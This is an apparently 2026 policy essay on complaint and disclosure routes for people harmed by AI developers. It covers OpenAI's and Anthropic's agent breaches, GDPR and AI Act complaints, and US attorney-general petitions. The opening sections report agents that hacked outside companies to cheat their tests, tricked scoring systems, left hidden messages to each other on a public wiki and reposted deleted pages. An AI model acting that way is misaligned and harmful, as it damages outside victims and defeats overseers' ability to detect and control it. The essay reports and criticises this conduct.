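OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Before the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, a commentary arguing for independent verification, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody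 detected either at the time. They do not say who told the three companies, or when. A company that had noticed nothing would have had no reason to contact Anthropic first.

For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits to exchange tips on cheating in their tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the moderators noticed the activity and began deleting the pages in June, and that one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this was weak evidence of the company's involvement, since anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher".

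Stronger evidence came from outside researchers, who found that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The company confirmed its role only after Reuters reported the story in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say in its statement when it learned of the wiki.

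Hugging Face had a security team, forensic specialists and a business relationship with the company responsible, while the wiki had moderators who could delete pages. Other victims may differ as much in their chances of tracing an intruder, and there may be many more of them. California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, called it one of 80 known incidents, according to the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt.

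### What publication gave Hugging Face

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face could already see what the agents had done on its servers, but not why. The reports explained that the agents were looking for the answers to their hacking test. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they had found a way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days on tricking the scoring system into accepting it. Knowing the agents' motive is useful to Hugging Face because a firm that has lost credentials to an intruder has to judge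 whether the intruder wanted its customers' data.

Hugging Face also could not have known what OpenAI's staff had seen before the attack. In late May, more than six weeks earlier, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a run of the same hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI released the same day, uses "should have" instead, which would be much more useful to a victim trying to prove negligence.

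If OpenAI had put all of this in a private reply to a complaint from Hugging Face, other firms could not have compared the agents' movements with their own logs, and legislators and journalists could not have questioned the company's account. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review that it started partly because of Hugging Face. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had settled the matter quietly in July, Services Australia and Anthropic's three victims might have found out later or never.

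The outside review was independent only within limits that OpenAI set. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They list 26 June to 13 July as the dates they covered, while OpenAI defined the incident as 7 to 13 July. This scope left out the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

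The investigators also studied the agents rather than the managers. OpenAI is still reviewing for itself whether staff responded properly to the warnings, which is probably the question a complainant would most want an outsider to answer. Hugging Face had no right to start the review or widen its scope, and no equivalent of the World Bank's Inspection Panel to turn to. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the investigators' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR itself has called on developers to log such incidents and have the most serious investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

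### The hearing in Sydney

The Australian government had more ways than Hugging Face to make OpenAI explain itself. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry into AI by apologising, saying "Our response here was not good enough," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

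Members of the inquiry asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. He agreed that they should have contacted ministers. His public answer gave new information about a decision inside the company, and the members could ask him follow-up questions.

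His answer explains the choice of inbox better than the four-week delay between OpenAI's internal record and its email. He came closest to explaining the delay when he said OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests that staff had waited until they understood more. Security staff often want to wait, because a false alarm can waste another organisation's time. But even an incomplete account would have let Services Australia start checking its own servers in August.

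At the hearing, Kwon also promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, give them regular updates, and review its agents' testing back to November 2025 for other breaches. As evidence that the new approach worked, he cited a case from the week before, in which OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia.

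The inquiry heard both companies' conclusions from searches of their own records. Altman had declined to appear. The fullest account of the Medicare notification now comes from government documents, which Senator Fatima Payman requested and the minister for government services tabled on 23 November. They show when officials read OpenAI's email and whom they told, but they cannot establish why OpenAI waited to send it.

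Albanese spoke to Altman directly, and a senior executive flew from the United States to apologise. Few victims could get this much. The moderators of a small wiki, for example, cannot call a hearing.

### Who had a duty to tell the victim

No American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told her that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover them. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

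The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two for the most serious. A developer could therefore meet the deadline while the owner of the affected site still knew nothing about the incident. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent a report about the German wiki, but would not say when it had arrived.

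Australia's data breach rules are meant to ensure that victims are told, but they place the duty on the organisation that holds the personal information. If the Medicare portal had contained patient records, Services Australia would have had to inform the privacy regulator and the patients at serious risk. OpenAI would have had no such duty under those rules merely because its agent had broken in. Patients would have had to wait for OpenAI to tell the agency and then for the agency to tell them. The agency has its own history of delay, which makes OpenAI's four weeks look less unusual. Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, including 117 that it reported at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

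It makes sense to put the duty to report a break-in on the holder of the data when the intruder is a criminal, because criminals don't report themselves. But an AI developer is an identifiable company with lawyers and logs of what its agents did, and it may be the only party that knows a break-in took place. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* quotes Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, as saying that Australians were "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

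Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. A rule that required disclosure only to a regulator would help the government see a pattern, but victims would still depend on the regulator to tell them.

### Promises that run in one direction

OpenAI has become more definite about notifying affected parties since the summer. In its August report, it planned to clarify who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate", which left the company to judge when to tell a victim. In September it promised to publish a framework for reporting incidents in which its models behave in unintended ways. By October, Kwon was promising to notify affected parties even when OpenAI didn't fully understand what had happened.

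These promises help people whose cases OpenAI finds, but they do little for someone who sees signs of an agent on her own system and wants to know whose it is. The wiki's moderators were in that position in June, and so was Hugging Face for several days in July, even while it was in contact with OpenAI. They needed somewhere to send their logs and someone to tell them whether the agent was OpenAI's. None of the promises includes a contact point for this, and ordinary abuse-reporting forms are written for people who already know which company's product was involved.

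Such a contact point would attract mistaken enquiries, and a developer might hesitate to confirm details of secret research to a stranger. But the developer could search its records for the times, addresses and account names in an enquiry and answer yes or no. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their own match on 20 July by comparing a few credentials and a server name.

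## European complaint rights: data protection law and the AI Act

In Europe, someone who gets no useful answer from an AI developer can sometimes complain to a public authority with the power to demand the company's records. Two laws provide for this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives complainants far more rights than the AI Act does. It has applied since 2018 and covers organisations that handle information about identifiable people. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, covers AI systems and the models they run on.

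### What a complainant can demand under the GDPR

The GDPR protects "personal data", meaning any information about an identifiable person. It places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A photograph of a woman is personal data, and so is a sentence about her, even a false one. She can rely on the regulation even if she is not the controller's customer.

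Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone who believes that a controller has handled her data unlawfully may complain to a supervisory authority, the public body that enforces the regulation in her country. She can choose the authority where she lives, works or believes the breach happened. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell her about its progress and the outcome. It can order the controller to hand over any information it needs for the investigation, which makes the procedure similar to an inspection.

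Article 78 of the GDPR lets a complainant take the data protection authority to court. She can challenge a decision that rejects her complaint, and she can sue if the authority doesn't handle it or doesn't tell her about the complaint's progress or outcome within three months. People who complain to Meta's Oversight Board or the World Bank's Inspection Panel have no comparable right. But an authority can meet the three-month deadline without reaching a decision, by writing to say that the investigation continues. A court also can't always make the authority punish a breach. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Land Hessen* that an authority may leave a breach unpunished if no further step is needed to put things right.

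Article 80 of the GDPR lets an affected person authorise a non-profit that works on data protection to complain and go to court on their behalf. EU countries may also let these non-profits complain without anyone's authorisation, which matters most when harm is spread across many people.

The GDPR helps only people whose complaint concerns their own personal data. A firm can't use it to complain about source code lost when an AI agent entered its servers, and a family living beside a data centre can't use it to complain about exhaust. It is much better suited to people about whom a chatbot has generated false statements.

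### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It said the two boys, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. Fortune (2025) reported that none of this had happened and that nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But Trondheim is his home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one.

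He contacted OpenAI, which sent him what noyb's *Complaint* of 20 March 2025 calls a "template-answer". Noyb ("none of your business"), a Vienna non-profit that brings data protection cases across Europe, filed the complaint for him under Article 80 with Datatilsynet, Norway's supervisory authority. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR.

Part of the harm to Holmen was the risk of further harm. The complaint describes him as deeply troubled and afraid of what would happen if the story spread in his community, but it doesn't claim that anyone else had seen it. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* quotes him as saying he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it. He might have struggled to show a legally recognised injury in a negligence suit, but the GDPR doesn't require him to show one before an authority will handle his complaint.

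The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb argues that the story was false, that it was about Holmen, and that OpenAI should have prevented it. It also cites OpenAI's warning that answers may not accurately reflect real people, which it treats as an admission that the company cannot comply. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, said that a "tiny" disclaimer "clearly isn't enough", according to TRT World.

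The warning proves less than noyb suggests, because a company can admit that its product makes mistakes and still claim to have taken every reasonable step to avoid them. OpenAI could argue that a language model produces likely sequences of words, that nobody can check every possible sentence about every person, and that adding web search was a reasonable step. To assess this argument, an authority would need to know how often ChatGPT falsely accused private citizens of crimes, what OpenAI knew about it, and which filters OpenAI had tested or rejected. Holmen has none of this information, but Datatilsynet could demand it if it has authority over the case.

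noyb asked Datatilsynet for three things:

- An order to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further so that it gives accurate results about Holmen.
- A temporary restriction on processing his data during the investigation.
- A fine, which noyb could only suggest.

The complaint doesn't request compensation, which a supervisory authority cannot award, or an explanation of how the story arose. An authority would probably have to find that explanation anyway to write a sensible order. Deleting a stored conversation is much easier than making sure a model never produces the same story in reply to a differently worded question.

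It is also unclear what remains to be corrected. After Holmen asked his question, OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, which then stopped describing him as a murderer. According to TRT World, noyb said the false information was still in the system. In the complaint itself, noyb is more cautious, noting that the original conversation still exists and that web search might make the story less likely to return. An outsider can't tell whether the model would still produce the story without the search results, but OpenAI could test this quickly.

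noyb had raised a similar problem in April 2024, when it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept getting the birth date of its founder, Max Schrems, wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it said this was impossible, according to TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*, and offered only to block the information on certain prompts, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*. The 2024 complaint also accused OpenAI of failing to tell Schrems properly what data it held about him, while Holmen's is only about accuracy and concerns a far more damaging falsehood.

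### Norway or Ireland

Before Datatilsynet can rule on the murder story, somebody has to settle whether the case belongs to it. The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for companies whose use of data affects people in several countries. National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment generally leads the case.
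2. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which may object.
3. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if the first attempt fails.
4. The lead authority then has one month to adopt a final decision on that basis.

The procedure gives a company one main regulator and should prevent thirty authorities from issuing different orders. An authority outside the complainant's country may therefore control the pace of a complaint. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. If that office counts as its main establishment, the Irish Data Protection Commission is its lead regulator.

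noyb wanted to keep the case away from Ireland, whose regulator it accuses in the complaint of offering companies "protection by inaction". It argues that OpenAI makes the important decisions about ChatGPT in San Francisco, so the Dublin office can't be where the company decides how to use personal data. As evidence, it cites a shared office building and a LinkedIn search that found 22 employees, most of them in sales and customer support. It adds that even if the Irish company shares responsibility for the data, Holmen may choose to complain about the American one alone.

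The distinction between a sales office and a decision-making one is sound, but a LinkedIn search is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. noyb also points out that the Italian authority opened an investigation into OpenAI's video generator, Sora, in March 2024 without using the one-stop shop. But when the same authority closed its first ChatGPT investigation in December 2024, it passed any continuing breaches to Ireland because OpenAI had by then set up its European headquarters there.

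OpenAI knows where it makes its decisions, but Holmen's lawyers had to infer this from job titles. OpenAI's control of that evidence therefore affects which regulator handles the complaint, before anyone examines the model.

No decision on Holmen's complaint appears to be public as of early October 2026, more than eighteen months after noyb filed it. Such waits are common in noyb's cases. Its website listed 890 cases that month, of which 408 (46%) were still pending. The count includes new and old cases, so it doesn't give an average waiting time, and noyb chooses difficult cases against large companies. Still, a private citizen who complains alone is unlikely to be more persistent than an organisation with hundreds of cases.

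### The complaint right missing from the first AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, gave affected people no right to complain to the authorities that would enforce it. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the omission that year in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, warning that without such complaints, little would hold regulators to account for weak enforcement.

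The gap arose because the Commission modelled the AI Act on European product safety rules, under which manufacturers check their own goods and market surveillance authorities look for unsafe products on sale. Those rules are meant to remove dangerous products, such as a faulty toaster, from the market, while people injured by a product can sue the manufacturer under other laws. According to Recital 170, in the Act's preamble, EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems.

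The final AI Act added a right to complain. Under Article 85 of the text in force, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. This right is wider than the GDPR's because the complainant doesn't have to be a victim. For example, a charity could complain about a system that had harmed none of its members.

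The authority owes the complainant much less under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Under Article 85, complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance and handled through the authority's own procedures. The article sets no deadline, and unlike the GDPR it gives no express right to hear the outcome or to sue an authority that does nothing. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, describes the Act's rights as limited compared with those in laws such as the GDPR.

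The complainant must also find the right authority. For the man put in hospital by a chatbot's advice about two medicines, this depends on who built the product. If he used ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own model, the right authority is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. If he used a pharmacy's app that another company had built on the same model, it is usually a national authority. The AI Office also covers AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, including Instagram, YouTube and Google Search, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

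*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July, created this division of work. Most complaints about the leading developers' own chatbots and image generators therefore belong in Brussels, which avoids disputes over Ireland's role.

### What the AI Office can do about a picture

The woman whose former colleague made sexual pictures of her can rely on the same amendment. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits companies from putting AI systems on the market for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards.

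The amendment's introduction says these safeguards should also correct "observed or reported misuse". Its examples are refusal training, filters, and notice and action mechanisms. A company's abuse-reporting form could therefore become part of its legal defence, but the company would find its safeguards harder to defend if it had received her report and ignored it. Not every harmful picture breaches the ban, however. The company may have done enough if the man got round filters that met the current technical standard and it responded properly when it learned of this.

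An affected person can complain through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* in any official EU language. The form requires their name, contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. They receive a reference number, which OpenAI did not give Jane Doe when she reported her stalker. The AI Office will tell them if the complaint falls outside its remit. With their consent, the office may pass the complaint to a national authority.

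If the Office investigates, it can do almost everything she can't:

- order the company to give it access to the system and explain how it works
- make the company preserve documents and data
- enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff
- appoint outside experts to help it
- order the company to change the system so that it complies

It can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income until the company cooperates. These powers go well beyond those of the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which can read the Bank's files but can't order it to do anything.

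But the Office can enter only premises in the EU. A developer that trains its models in California may have few of the relevant records, and even fewer of the engineers, in Dublin or Paris, so investigators would depend on written demands for information. The threat of fines gives the company a strong reason to answer truthfully.

The woman has little part in the rest of the process. The company may see the Office's file, apart from confidential information and internal documents, and answer the preliminary findings. The amendment gives the complainant no matching right to comment on the company's evidence. The Office can accept binding commitments from the company and close the case without a finding of fault. It must publish that decision, so she could at least read the company's commitments. Any fine goes into the EU budget.

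The Office loses its power to act five years after an infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, five years after it ends. The period runs from the infringement even if she discovers the picture years later.

Most important, the Office can decline to investigate a complaint, because the amendment says only that it "may" use its powers after receiving one. Only a national authority can demand a reasoned answer. If such an authority has good grounds to suspect an infringement, it can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office must reply within four months, either saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not. If it goes ahead, it must also report major developments and the outcome.

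The woman might therefore do better to persuade her national authority to make the request. But the Office would then have to answer the authority, not her, and the amendment does not require the authority to take up her case or show her the reply.

### Complaints about the model itself

For many harms, the most important rules are the duties that Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act place on the company that trained the model. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

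Only the European Commission enforces these articles, through its AI Office, and its public complaint form does not cover them. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about them, but only from "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model. The channel is based on Article 89, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*. A downstream provider must identify the developer, describe the facts and give reasons for believing that the developer broke the Act.

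Article 90 of the AI Act allows a scientific panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. No individual has to show a personal injury first, so Article 90 could in principle address a danger spread over millions of people. But only the panel can issue an alert, and under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the Commission "may" then use its powers but isn't obliged to investigate.

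| Route to the AI Office | Who may use it | What it covers | What the Office must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 complaint | Any person or organisation | AI systems the Office supervises, but not the rules on models | Take the complaint into account |
| Request under the amended Article 75 | National market surveillance authorities | AI systems the Office supervises | Answer within four months, with reasons if it declines to act |
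| Article 89 complaint | Downstream providers | The rules on models | The Commission promises to examine the information |
| Article 90 alert | The scientific panel | Risks at Union level, and models that meet the systemic-risk test | Decide whether to use its powers |

An AI agent could enter a European firm's servers during a developer's test, as happened to Hugging Face. If the developer broke the AI Act, it most likely broke its duties to reduce systemic risk, secure the model or report the incident. The firm can't complain about any of these through the public form. It can use the downstream channel only if it also sells a product built on the developer's model, such as a customer-service tool, however much damage it suffered.

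Article 85 arguably gives a wider right to complain, because it covers infringements of "the provisions of this Regulation", which include Articles 53 to 55. On that reading, the Commission's form is narrower than the law. But Article 85 sends complaints to a market surveillance authority, and the Act gives the Commission separate powers over models. Recital 162 also supports the narrower reading. It lists the Office's own initiative, its monitoring and requests from market surveillance authorities as grounds for investigating a developer, and adds only that downstream providers should be able to complain.

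Even if a court adopted the wider reading, the firm would gain only the right to have its complaint taken into account. As the law stands, a person harmed by a general-purpose model cannot require the AI Office to examine whether the developer broke the rules for such models. She can write to the Office, which may then investigate on its own initiative. If it ignores her, she can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot force the Commission to open a case.

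The public form doesn't solve the problem either. The hospitalised man can use it to complain about ChatGPT as a system, but it is hard to say which rule for systems ChatGPT broke by giving him a wrong answer about medicines. The ban on certain practices doesn't obviously cover such an answer, and the transparency rules deal with matters such as labelling AI-made content. The stricter rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and may never cover a general chatbot. A complaint that OpenAI tested the model carelessly before release would fall under the articles that the form excludes.

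There are reasons to give the downstream channel to businesses, which receive technical documents from the developer, can often tell whether something is missing, and are few enough for a small office to answer. Nothing in the Commission's description requires them to have been harmed themselves, so a downstream provider could in principle bring a complaint that mainly concerns other people.

A small company would need some courage to complain to the Commission about the developer whose model its product depends on. The complaint is not anonymous, the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and the developer can get access to the file to defend itself, as PPC Land points out. Staff and others who work with a developer get more protection, because they can report breaches of the rules on AI models anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. They can also use the tool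 to follow progress and answer questions from the AI Office.

### A contact for copyright holders

Copyright holders can complain directly to many developers. In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show they comply with the AI Act's rules for models. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to name an electronic point of contact for copyright holders and to accept their complaints.

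Authors, publishers and other affected rightsholders may use the contact themselves or through authorised representatives, including the collecting societies that manage rights for many authors at once. A novelist could therefore complain to OpenAI through her collecting society. A complaint must be precise and supported by evidence, and it must allege that the company broke a commitment in the copyright chapter, such as the commitment to respect machine-readable notices against crawling a site for training data.

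Her publisher may be able to use its server logs to prove that a crawler ignored such a notice on its website. But if the developer got her novel from someone else's dataset, she may have no evidence. The public summary of training data that the AI Act requires describes the main sources and doesn't list every book.

A signatory must handle complaints diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time. It can disregard a complaint that is clearly unfounded or identical to one it has already answered from the same rightsholder. The code sets no deadline in days and doesn't provide for independent review of the company's answer. Judged by the UN's criteria for complaint mechanisms, the contact is strongest on accessibility and weakest on independence.

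By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made no promise about copyright complaints, and Meta refused to sign. Article 53 still requires both xAI and Meta to have a copyright policy.

If a signatory ignores the novelist, the AI Office could treat this as a sign that the signatory isn't applying its copyright policy. But she can't report it through the public complaint form, because the form excludes Article 53. A large publisher that runs its own chatbot on the developer's model could use the downstream channel. The code doesn't affect the novelist's right to sue for infringement, but she would have to pay for the lawsuit.

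### The first two months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for models on 2 August 2026, a year after those rules took effect. On the same day, the AI Office began enforcing the transparency rules and the existing bans for the systems it supervises, according to the announcement reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission had its complaint forms ready by then.

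The Office's handling of the complaints is hard to judge. It explains how to file through the two complaint channels but gives no figures for complaints received, examined or rejected. By early October, no decision against a developer that began with a complaint appears to have become public. Two months is too short to conclude much from this, since the Office has four months just to tell a national authority whether it will act.

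The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a company's system has broken the AI Act or accepts a company's commitments, but it doesn't have to publish a decision not to investigate a complaint. The public will therefore see only the complaints that succeed, unless the Commission chooses to publish how many it rejects and why, as the UN's human rights office recommends for private complaint mechanisms.

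## Complaints to American attorneys general and regulators

Unlike European data protection law, no national law in the United States requires an authority to investigate a complaint about an AI developer. Americans can instead ask a public officer to use powers that individuals lack. The officer is usually a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can demand a company's records and sue it on behalf of the state's people. Anyone may write to an attorney general, even without an injury that a court would recognise.

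The woman whose former colleague made sexual pictures of her could ask California's attorney general to find out why the image generator's filter failed. He could order the developer to hand over its test results and earlier reports. But he doesn't have to, and she has no practical way to make him. An attorney general represents the public, so he may prefer a case that affects thousands of people to one that badly hurt a single person. He also has limited staff, may doubt that he can prove a breach, and in most states has to win elections. If he acts, he decides what to demand and when to settle.

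Attorneys general have had an unusual hold over OpenAI because it began as a charity.

### Who may enforce a charity's promises

OpenAI's 2015 founding certificate declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues, 2025) explains that California law treats such property as held in a charitable trust. The organisation can spend it only on the purposes it declared.

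A private trust has named beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee for misusing the money. OpenAI's declared beneficiary was humanity. Because a charity may serve a group "indefinite as to numbers and individuals", as a California court put it, no member has a distinct share to claim. The law has therefore long let the attorney general act for all of them. The attorney general can question a charity's officers under oath, order them to produce documents, and ask a court to stop a breach.

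Few people other than the attorney general can enforce a charity's promises. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court gave the attorney general primary responsibility for enforcement but also let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the others. The attorney general can also authorise an outsider to sue, at his discretion.

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $44 million in its early years, sued the company and its leaders for abandoning their charitable mission. The federal court let *Musk v. Altman* go to trial in spring 2026, so it did not treat the attorney general as the only person who could bring such a claim. But Musk was a co-founder and a major donor. Someone who merely fears harm from OpenAI's models is not in his position, even if she pays for a monthly subscription.

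### The petition and OpenAI's reply

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. Leaders of about 50 foundations, labour groups and non-profits objected in a petition they sent on 9 April 2025 to the Public Inquiry Unit of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

The petitioners argued that OpenAI had moved its staff, research and computing from the non-profit to the for-profit arm in 2019, and that the law allowed this only because the non-profit's board kept control. When that board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, people with a financial interest in the company got the decision reversed. The petitioners took this as proof that the board's control was already weak, and said the new plan would remove it. They also objected that OpenAI had dropped a founding commitment to open-source research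 after accepting donations on that basis.

The petitioners asked Bonta to require OpenAI to fund independent foundations with the value of its charitable assets. California regulators had required the same of non-profit health providers that became commercial companies in the 1990s.

These groups were only asking an officer who already represented the public to sue. Nobody had authorised them to speak for humanity, but that would be a serious objection only if they were claiming a right to bring the case themselves.

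OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". Ten days earlier, OpenAI had given way on the main point by announcing that the non-profit would stay in control, with the sole power to appoint the new corporation's directors and the power to remove them at any time.

The petition may have contributed to this, but it was not the only pressure. OpenAI credited talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The petitioners acknowledged that Bonta had opened an investigation before they wrote.

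In its reply, OpenAI also maintained that the non-profit had received fair market value for what it transferred in 2019, based on an independent valuation. It defended the new structure as necessary for raising money, because many potential investors had declined to invest in the old one. It said the petition's legal arguments echoed those of competitors, such as Musk, who would profit if OpenAI failed.

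A competitor can still be right about the law. Outsiders can't judge the valuation without seeing it, but Bonta could order OpenAI to produce it. He could also check his own files on a smaller dispute. The petitioners argued that the law had required OpenAI to report the 2019 transfer to his office. OpenAI replied that it had reported the transfer, but the filing it cited dates from November 2020.

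### What California and Delaware secured

Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, used their review of the plan to raise a different complaint. In September 2025 they met OpenAI's lawyers and then wrote to the company about reports of dangerous conversations between chatbots and their users. They cited the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and concluded that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work," according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that they also reminded OpenAI in the letter that its plan "is subject to review."

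The two attorneys general had no broad authority to approve chatbots. But OpenAI had to listen to them on safety because it needed them not to oppose its restructuring, which gave them leverage that bereaved families lacked.

OpenAI's restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said that a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets, the priority of safety, and OpenAI's continued presence in California.

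| What the petition asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| A full investigation, with forensic accounting | Bonta's office investigated, but he announced the result as a negotiated agreement |
| A lawsuit to halt the restructuring until its problems were resolved | The restructuring went ahead on agreed conditions |
| A valuation of the charitable assets of at least $97.4 billion, the sum Musk and other investors had offered | The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion |
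| Transfer of the assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI | The foundation kept both its stake and its control of the company |

The most useful condition for outsiders in the agreement with Delaware is that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, without weighing stockholders' interests as directors usually do. The safety committee keeps its powers, and OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

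These terms go further than anything an affected person could have won alone. But the petitioners did not negotiate them and have no part in enforcing them. If they think OpenAI has violated the terms, they have to write to Bonta again.

On 6 May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from the Musk trial. ArcaMax reported that in another letter the coalition alleged that Altman and other present or former OpenAI leaders owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI does business, and called this "evidence of self-dealing". The trial and a stock market filing had given the coalition documents it could not have demanded itself, but it still needed to persuade Bonta that they mattered.

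### Reporting an incident under SB 53

Since January 2026, Californians have had a more specific place to send some complaints. SB 53, the law that gives developers' safety staff an internal channel, also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a system where developers must report "critical safety incidents" and members of the public may also report them.

A report includes the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as critical, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Someone outside the company may find the last two hard to supply. The law treats reports differently depending on who sent them.

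| | Report from a developer | Report from a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
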